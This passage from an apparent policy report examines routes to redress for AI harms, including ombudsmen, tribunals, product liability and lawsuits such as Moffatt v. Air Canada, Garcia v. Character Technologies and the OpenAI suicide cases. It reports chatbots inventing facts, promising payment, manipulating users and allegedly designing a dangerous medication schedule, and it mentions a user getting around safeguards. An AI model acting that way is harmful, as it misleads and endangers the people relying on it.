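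The government had already taken a different approach. Its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation said that the government would not create new rights or routes to redress at that stage, and asked existing regulators to clarify the routes that people already had. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government continued to rely on existing regulators. It did support a single point of contact for companies. In 2024 four regulators, including the ICO and Ofcom, opened a trial service to answer innovators' questions that involved more than one regulator, but people harmed by AI had no equivalent.

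### Designing one

A new body could decide complaints and order compensation, or it could receive every complaint about AI and forward each one to the right body. Forwarding would be cheaper and less controversial, but complainants would get only what the body handling their complaint could offer. If a worker complained about shifts, the ICO might do no more than record the complaint.

A body that awarded compensation would need companies to join. Telecoms and financial schemes can rely on a regulator that knows which companies belong to the industry. A scheme for developers of general-purpose chatbots would have a few large members and could handle complaints about false statements and bad advice, but it would not cover employers, landlords and police forces that use AI. If it included everyone who used AI on other people, nearly every large organisation in the country would have to join.

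The members would presumably pay through a levy and a fee for each case, as financial firms do. Suppose 30 million people in the UK used chatbots and one in 1,000 complained each year. At the Financial Ombudsman Service's cost per case, those 30,000 cases would cost about £35 million. Large developers could afford that, but a fee of several hundred pounds per case would far exceed what they earn from a free user, so they would have a strong reason to settle small claims and perhaps to close the accounts of people who complained. Taxpayers could pay instead, but the ICO's backlog shows how a public body can struggle when demand grows faster than its staff. The AI Act has a partial alternative, which lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its enforcement from a company that broke the rules, but this would not pay for complaints that companies win.

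Whether a complaint body's decisions should be binding depends partly on who has to obey them. In 2025, EU institutions accepted 89% of the European Ombudsman's non-binding proposals for resolving complaints during inquiries. Public institutions have political reasons to cooperate with an ombudsman, but a private developer facing thousands of similar claims has financial reasons not to. A decision that binds the company if the complainant accepts it, as in the financial scheme, would be more useful against developers. Some orders, such as one to remove a false statement from a model, would still be hard to carry out.

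Foreign companies might ignore an ombudsman's decisions, as Clearview AI has largely avoided paying European fines. An ombudsman that can only order payment would therefore need the support of a regulator that can remove a product from the national market. If the developer is unknown, the complaint could go against the organisation that used the system, as it does in financial services, and that organisation could then try to recover its costs from the supplier. This does not help someone targeted by an anonymous person with a deepfake app. The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI privately, and an ombudsman could not order them to join its scheme.

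Regulators would also need to learn from individual cases. An AI ombudsman could record the product and developer in every case and alert the regulator to any patterns. The ICO records only the organisation. Financial regulation allows super-complaints, in which an approved consumer organisation reports a problem affecting many people and the FCA must respond within 90 days. AWO counted this among the strengths of financial regulation. A similar right for campaign groups would suit problems that individuals are unlikely to notice, such as the Facebook job adverts.

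### Chatbots that recommend an ombudsman

Any new body would also have to handle complaints prompted by AI tools. The European Ombudsman, who deals with complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the 2,264 in 2024. The office believes the rise is partly due to AI tools, which suggest it to people who look for help with the EU administration, but it does not estimate how much of the rise they caused.

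Inquiries rose much less than complaints, by 19%, from 415 to 492. They were equivalent to 18% of complaints in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so many of the extra complaints probably concerned matters that the office could not investigate. The office has responded by hiring an AI officer, setting up a task force and trying to reduce complaints outside its mandate. It has also explored using AI to summarise long documents, but not to decide cases.

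Chatbots are therefore improving access in one respect, because many people do not know which complaint bodies exist. But someone sent to the wrong ombudsman loses time, and staff must answer complaints they cannot help with. Misdirected complaints could be a bigger problem for a body with "AI" in its name, because chatbots might recommend it for any complaint involving a computer. A referral service could pass on most of these complaints, but the body would need enough staff to do that before it decided any cases.

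### The case against a new body

The main argument against an AI ombudsman is that existing law already covers most of the harm. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds India's Consumer Protection Act broadly adequate for AI systems that consumers deal with directly. It sees the main problems as enforcement bodies' lack of technical capacity and consumers' lack of awareness. It recommends that India's AI Safety Institute build this capacity in the country's consumer forums, which decide disputes between customers and companies. By contrast, people in India often go to court to protect their personality rights, which cover the use of someone's name, face or voice. Many of these claimants are celebrities, who can afford lawyers and quickly hear about deepfakes of themselves.

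It is also hard to define a complaint body's remit by whether a case involves AI. The Arkansas and Idaho care formulas did as much damage as a more advanced system could have done, but a body that accepted only AI complaints would first have to decide whether they counted as AI. Companies could use that question to delay cases, and the people affected often could not answer it because they cannot see how the decision was made. The body's staff would also need to understand mortgages, recruitment or disability care, which specialist bodies already do.

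These arguments are strongest where a good ombudsman already exists, as in financial services. They are much weaker for a job applicant in the UK, or for someone who relies on a general-purpose chatbot's advice about a pension. But an employment ombudsman would help all applicants and workers treated unfairly by an employer, with or without software, and chatbot developers could join a scheme that already handles consumer disputes. Existing bodies would still struggle to notice when the same faulty product harms people in several sectors. A shared register of complaints, sorted by product and developer, could help them see this without a new ombudsman to decide the cases.

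## Tribunals and small claims courts

A tribunal can order a company to pay compensation even if it belongs to no complaints scheme, so it can help some people whom ombudsmen have to turn away. An ombudsman investigates a complaint, whereas a tribunal decides which side has proved its legal case, and the two sides mostly have to produce the evidence themselves. The tribunal's decision binds both sides, whether or not the claimant accepts it. A claimant who loses usually can't start again in court.

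Tribunals charge lower fees than ordinary courts, have looser rules and are meant to be usable without a lawyer, but the law limits them to certain subjects or small sums. Many countries' ordinary courts also have a small claims procedure that works in much the same way. Some tribunals review decisions by public bodies such as the ICO or a welfare agency.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, was Canada's first online tribunal. It hears claims for up to C$5,000, along with apartment building disputes, some vehicle accident disputes and claims about intimate images. In most cases a claimant answers a free online questionnaire, files the claim and tries to negotiate, at first directly and then with a case manager's help. If that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually from documents alone, and may consider evidence that a court would not admit.

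### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. An employee told him by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. He bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent almost three months asking for a refund. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

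Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal without a lawyer. He did not name a legal basis for his claim, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, identified it as negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the five things that he had to prove on the balance of probabilities:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care. It did, because he was its customer.
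2. The information was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
3. The airline had been negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. He had reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.
5. Relying on it had cost him money. Rivers accepted that he would not have flown at short notice if he had expected to pay the full fare.

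Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions is therefore his paraphrase. He rejected the airline's position because the chatbot was part of its website, and it was responsible for everything there. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline much, since companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

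The airline also lost because it produced so little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, and it denied Moffatt's account of the reduced fare without saying what the fare was. Rivers inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 within 14 days: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for the fees Moffatt had paid. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

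### Later rulings on chatbot errors

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The finding of negligence is the thinnest part. Air Canada gave no information about its chatbot, so Rivers never had to consider how much testing would have been enough. A company that could document its testing might have a better defence.

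In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result under different law. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no such qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment, sued under the law against misleading commercial practices and did not have to find a patient who had lost money. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it and that its training material contained no such error. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control. As proof, it noted that the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter once the association complained.

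The Hamm court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also awarded the association €260 for its warning letter. Patients got no money. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A German court went further in June 2026 by holding Google liable for its AI search summaries, which cover far more than Google's own services. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Rivers had likewise rejected the idea that customers should check one part of a website against another.

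A Chinese user who had also relied on a chatbot's answer lost his case. In June 2025 he asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it generated a promise to pay RMB 100,000 if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for RMB 9,999, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the court saw the app as a service, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault, and an error alone did not prove fault. The promise did not bind the developer either, because an AI system has no legal personality and cannot act as a company's agent.

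The Hangzhou and Air Canada rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Neither treated the chatbot as a legal person, and both required fault. The facts differed, since Moffatt had asked a company about its own prices and then bought its tickets, while the Chinese user had asked a general-purpose app about somebody else's campus. The main disagreement is over evidence of care. Rivers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline did not explain, whereas Chinese courts, according to Liang, have accepted clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards as a defence.

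In June 2026, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* found no similar decision in the US. A California statute already bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The tribunal's record

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows a service that people mostly like and that is becoming slower.

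| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7,260 | 7,815 | 8,806 |
| Claims closed | 4,755 | 6,126 | 6,928 |
| Claims open at year end | 4,447 | 6,166 | 8,044 |
| Average time to close a claim | 150 days | 208 days | 277 days |
| Cost per claim, excluding one-off projects | C$2,538 | C$2,016 | C$2,109 |
| Users who felt fairly treated | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Users who thought the tribunal was timely | 67% | 60% | 51% |

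Small claims at the Civil Resolution Tribunal took 250 days on average in 2024/25. The tribunal blames rising demand and a staff shortage, which it attributes to its budget. A strike then cut the number of cases it closed in October 2025 by about 55%, according to *CRT Key Statistics* (2025). By mid-2026 it had 6,735 open small claims, up from 4,589 in March 2025. In one month it received 635 small claims and closed 548.

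The satisfaction figures may not be representative, because only 4% of the people invited to take the survey in 2024/25 completed it, and 71% of those were claimants. The tribunal reports that only a quarter of the people who used its online questionnaire went on to file a claim. It suggests that many of the rest settled their disputes themselves, but others may have given up.

Fees covered about 4% of the tribunal's spending, so taxpayers paid for nearly all of it. The average cost per claim was more than three times what Moffatt won in damages, although small claims generally cost less than average. This spending is easier to justify if a decision also influences how other companies behave.

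Small claims in the ordinary courts of England and Wales are also slow. The median wait for a trial was 36.1 weeks in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly*. That figure covers only cases that reached a trial, while the Canadian average includes claims that people withdrew early, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Whether winners get paid

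The Civil Resolution Tribunal does not enforce its own orders, which is one of users' main complaints. If the loser doesn't pay, the winner has to file the order with the Provincial Court of British Columbia, where it has the same force as a court judgment, and then use the court's procedures, such as taking money from a bank account. This means more forms, fees and waiting over a debt of a few hundred dollars. Nobody has published the share of the tribunal's awards that winners receive.

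Awards made by default are the most doubtful. If a respondent does not reply in time, the tribunal generally assumes that the respondent is liable. In 2024/25, 22% of small claims ended in a default or a similar ruling against someone who broke the tribunal's rules, almost as many as the 23% that ended in a full decision. In one month in mid-2026, the share was 35% (190 of 548). Some of these respondents never received the papers, and in 2024/25 the tribunal granted 73 of 83 requests to cancel such decisions. Others may have ignored the claim, and a company that does so may well ignore the order too.

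The pattern is more extreme in England and Wales, where 94% of the 368,000 county court judgments made from April to June 2026 were default judgments, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. Most of these cases are businesses pursuing debts, so the figure is weak evidence about consumers' claims against companies, but it shows how often a court judgment settles only who owes the money.

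Someone in Moffatt's position has a good chance of being paid because an airline has a reputation to protect and assets that local courts can reach. Payment is less likely from a small developer abroad, who can ignore the tribunal and leave the winner with an order that only a foreign court could enforce.

### Manjang v. Uber Eats

Employment tribunals in Britain hear discrimination claims with no cap on compensation and can order the other side to disclose documents. Pa Edrissa Manjang's case shows how long a claim can take when a claimant needs those powers.

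Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app later started asking couriers for selfies, which Microsoft software could compare with their profile photos. On 30 April 2021 Uber told him it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account, and then that he had failed a photo check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a person to look at the pictures. Uber's support staff upheld the suspension, citing "continued mismatches".

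He began the claims process in July 2021, within the three-month limit that then applied, and filed his claim at the start of October. Uber had restored his account in September but had not told him. Uber said it learned of that decision only from press reports that he intended to sue.

Uber then changed its explanation, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022). Uber now said that Manjang had passed all 36 checks he had sent to the software. Human reviewers had rejected one selfie in December 2020, and in April 2021 the system had flagged several log-ins that suggested someone else was using his account. Staff later recovered the rejected selfie and decided that, though dark, it probably showed him. Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, or to make him pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue, arguing that he had blamed the software for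 something it had not done.

Employment Judge Frazer refused Uber's application in July 2022. Manjang could hardly have described a process that Uber had misdescribed to him, so she let him argue in the alternative that the human checks were discriminatory. Uber appealed, and the appeal judge sent the matter back for Frazer to reconsider.

By that hearing in September 2023, the case papers ran to 847 pages, and Uber had disclosed that a rule it called McFly led to deactivation after four suspicious log-ins and one past failed photo check. The reviewers' mistake had therefore counted against Manjang months later. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023), the judge still found it unclear how far facial recognition influenced the decision. She again refused to strike out the claim or order a deposit, and withdrew only one of the additions she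 had allowed.

Manjang paid no tribunal fee, but he needed lawyers. Uber had two barristers at the 2023 hearing, one of them a King's Counsel. Britain's equality regulator and his union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, paid for his case, and he said afterwards that he could not have challenged a very large corporation without their help.

The parties settled in March 2024, about two and a half years after Manjang filed his claim and eight months before a scheduled 17-day final hearing. They did not disclose the amount. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* says Uber never fully explained to him why it had restored his account. The BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Uber maintained its checks included "robust human review". BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out that,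 because of the settlement, the tribunal never tested whether the software was biased. The tribunal also never decided whether couriers like Manjang had the employment status needed for such a claim, which Uber had left open to dispute.

### Limits

A small claims tribunal suits an error that a customer can prove with a screenshot. Moffatt did not need to know how the chatbot worked because the airline's web page showed that the answer was wrong, but a rejected job applicant has no such page. A tribunal can hold a company's silence against it, as in Rivers, but a company that produces a few selected records is harder to deal with. People without lawyers may not know what to ask for. In a 2024 case about a ceiling repair, the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the Civil Resolution Tribunal had no duty to order an inspection that neither side had requested.

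The C$5,000 limit would also exclude claims for a lost job or home, and splitting a large loss into several small claims is generally not allowed. Lawmakers can raise the limit for one kind of harm. In March 2026 the tribunal's maximum award for the sharing of an intimate image without consent rose from C$5,000 to C$75,000. The law covers altered images, including deepfakes. These claims take 58 days on average, and applying for an order to remove an image is free. Victims can send that order to websites, and the tribunal can fine a person or platform that disobeys it.

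Other victims gain little from one person's win. Rivers's order did nothing for other passengers who had received the same answer, though Air Canada had said it would update the chatbot. Each of them would have had to bring a claim and prove that they had relied on the answer. Collecting similar claims may become easier in British Columbia. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2026 that airline passengers can transfer their claims for flight disruption to third parties, who can bring them before the tribunal (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). This works well for standard sums but would work less well for chatbot errors, where each customer may have received a different answer and lost a different amount.

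A tribunal's decision also doesn't usually bind later cases. Another member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) could disagree with Rivers, and a first-instance employment judge doesn't have to follow a colleague's decision. Losing parties seldom take small claims to a higher court that could set a precedent. In 2024/25 people applied for judicial review of only 18 of the CRT's small claims decisions. A company has little reason to appeal over C$812, and one that expects to lose a larger case can settle before there is a ruling that others could cite.

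## Individual lawsuits over injury, false statements and wrongful arrest

Most tribunals cannot hear claims over a death, a ruined reputation or wrongful imprisonment, because the sum is too large or the subject is outside their remit, so these claims go to the ordinary courts. A court can usually award damages without a fixed limit and order each side to hand over documents, and appeal rulings bind the courts below. Claimants must still sue on an established legal ground, and the main ones are all much older than AI.

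| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement, a broken term and a resulting loss | Many victims have no contract with the company, and its terms often limit what it owes |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a foreseeable loss that the failure caused | A careful company's system can still make mistakes, and the evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
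| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or damage, but not carelessness | Courts disagree about whether software is a product and whether a chatbot's words can be a defect |
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant that reached someone else; in the US, also fault | Often only one person saw the statement, and that person may not have believed it |

### Contract and negligence

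A contract claim is simple when the company broke a clear promise to a customer, but it is seldom worth much against a chatbot developer. OpenAI's US terms, for example, have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Some companies' terms also require private arbitration. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury that its negligence caused. Contract claims don't help someone like Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman jailed after a false face match, because she had no contract with the software company or the police.

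A person can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. The Taskforce starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person, so only people and companies can be liable. It also takes the view that courts can apply the ordinary principles of negligence. The statement does not bind judges, but the English courts relied on the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets, so they will probably take this one seriously.

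This approach rules out the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but it can also make claims harder to win. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's careless mistakes at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. The rule does not extend to software because it requires a person who committed the wrong. If a clerk gives a customer careless advice, the bank is liable however well it trained the clerk. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the bank can argue that it chose, tested and supervised the chatbot with care. The customer can reply that the chatbot's words were the bank's own, as the tribunal in British Columbia held of Air Canada's chatbot in Moffatt's case, but would normally still have to show that the bank was careless.

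English law generally asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and developers now know that chatbots sometimes invent facts and that distressed people confide in them. The defence that nobody could have predicted the particular answer that caused the harm is therefore weaker than it sounds. Claimants will find it harder to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and that doing it would have prevented the harm. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, unless the company took responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the claimant. For psychological harm, they require a recognised psychiatric illness, not just distress.

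### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. It is liable if its product was less safe than people could reasonably expect and the defect caused the damage. The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985, and lawyers argued for decades over whether it covered software without a physical object. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles this by defining software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet.

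The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. Products already on sale stay under the old rules. Courts may have to decide whether a chatbot that first appeared in 2022, and whose underlying model has changed several times since, counts as a new product.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove:

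- **Disclosure.** If claimants present enough evidence to make their case plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused it.
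- **Presumed cause.** Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume them.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but a company that keeps its system secret now risks losing the case for that reason. A court may also presume that a product is defective if its developer broke the AI Act's safety requirements.

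The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. It therefore offers no remedy to a rejected job applicant or to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. A developer may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a harmful answer was information rather than a fault in the software.

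In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which dealt with fault-based claims and would have covered some of the excluded harms. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's own law. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's older directive, does not mention software, and the Law Commission is reviewing it.

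### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major US lawsuit over a chatbot user's death tested whether a chatbot counts as a product without any such legislation. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with fictional characters and imitations of celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, in federal court that October.

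She also sued Google and the developer's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google had rehired them in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence for some of the technology. The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

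Garcia alleged that her son had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also alleged that the app presented its characters as real people, lacked proper protection for children and did not adequately warn parents. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

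The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At this stage a US judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. In her ruling of 20 May 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed and dismissed the emotional distress claim. She made two decisions that matter for later cases:

- **Speech.** The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave users a right to receive what the chatbots generated. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.
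- **Product.** Conway treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks. She did not extend this to the ideas expressed in the conversations.

She also allowed claims against Google to continue, partly on the basis that it might have supplied a component of a defective product.

An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, describes the product question as still open after this ruling. That is too cautious about what Conway decided but reasonable about its effect, because she ruled on allegations before anyone had tested the evidence, and other judges do not have to follow a trial court. The line between design and ideas would also have been difficult to apply at trial. A missing age check is clearly design, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter users is a design choice that appears only in its output.

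### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in several states. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), which republishes a CNN report, reports five cases. The terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. Garcia's case has since been dismissed without a trial.

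The families avoided a public trial over their children's private conversations, years of appeals and the risk of losing. But no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused a death, whether Google was responsible or what compensation would be fair. Conway never returned to the question of speech, and no appeal court considered it.

The secrecy also means that a family with a similar case cannot look up what earlier families received, so it may accept too little or hold out for too much, while the companies know every figure. Families are at less of a disadvantage if they hire a firm that has handled several of these cases, such as the Social Media Victims Law Center, though a confidentiality clause may restrict how its lawyers use what they know.

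### When the developer goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how its debts are handled or, as in this case, the sale of its business. Character Technologies had assets of between $50 million and $100 million and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

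Character.AI partly blamed its bankruptcy filing on potential liabilities from litigation, but its running costs seem to have been the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

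For anyone who has a claim but no settlement, a bankruptcy like this changes the case in several ways:

1. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Claimants have to submit their claims to the bankruptcy process by a deadline.
2. An injured person normally ranks as an ordinary unsecured creditor, alongside unpaid suppliers. Lenders with security over the company's assets come first, and so do the costs of the bankruptcy itself.
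3. The company seeks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) puts it. The buyer gets the app but not the liability for past injuries.
4. Claimants share whatever is left. If that is 10% of what the company owes unsecured creditors, a family with a valid claim for $5 million would receive $500,000.

The bids are modest for a company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney has bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual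 property and for certain of the company's legal claims. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month. If the company kept losing money at the August rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December.

People who do not yet know they have a claim are in the worst position. A parent may discover a child's conversations only after the deadline has passed and the money has gone. US courts do not always hold such people to a sale they had no chance to oppose, but winning that argument is expensive. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new General Motors over faults that predated the old company's bankruptcy, because the old company had not properly notified them.

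Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but the children's conversations are the main evidence in these lawsuits, so families who have not yet sued need the old company to preserve them.

Claimants can still sue others, because bankruptcy does not normally halt lawsuits against solvent co-defendants, and Conway had allowed claims against Google to go ahead. The company's insurers may also pay. Families who settled may not receive all their money if the company had not paid in full before it filed, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had because the terms are secret.

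### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a much larger defendant, and it is contesting its cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in San Francisco in August 2025 over their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The Raines claim that the chatbot was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also claim that OpenAI was negligent, alleging that its monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that the company never ended the conversations.

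OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Both sides have the complete chat logs, which is unusual for an AI case, so the dispute is over what OpenAI should have done about the conversations and whether that would have saved him. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, except in some cases, such as when the defendant had a special duty of care.

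In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination means that one judge handles the questions and evidence the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. The motion for coordination described five wrongful death claims, involving people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases. Coordination is a way of managing cases and does not suggest that the claims are strong, though National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a turning point for AI law.

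Later claims cover a wider range of harm:

- Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued in October 2026 over his 15-year-old son Mathias. He alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced a boy with no history of mental illness that life was suffering.
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).
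- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A woman has sued in Florida over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

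The epilepsy case may be the easiest of these to prove if the allegations are true, because a doctor can say whether the schedule was dangerous and whether following it caused the death. The Florida case looks the hardest because the victim was not a user and the gunman decided for himself to shoot.

Ethan Schulman, the judge in charge of the coordinated cases, faces the same question as Conway. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability and require the families to prove carelessness, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that OpenAI made design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that US courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like a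 traditional product component or safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. This approach helps claimants because even a defendant that wins may first have to disclose its internal testing and risk assessments.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have found a chatbot maker liable for a death or injury. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the court in Raine had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. The families who sued Character.AI have settlements, but the other plaintiffs' cases are unresolved. Several US states have also sued OpenAI, but a win for them would not itself decide any family's claim.

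### False statements

Defamation law should suit AI errors well, since a chatbot that invents a crime has produced a false and damaging statement. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was the first to get a court decision on such a claim against OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had no part in the case. The journalist checked the answer, found it was wrong and did not publish it.

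Walters sued in June 2023, and a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason gave several independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and he had seen signs that it could not read the document properly.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. Releasing a chatbot that is known to make mistakes was not in itself negligent, given OpenAI's efforts to reduce and warn of them. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk, and he could not.
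- Walters had suffered no loss. The only reader had not believed the statement, and Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued.

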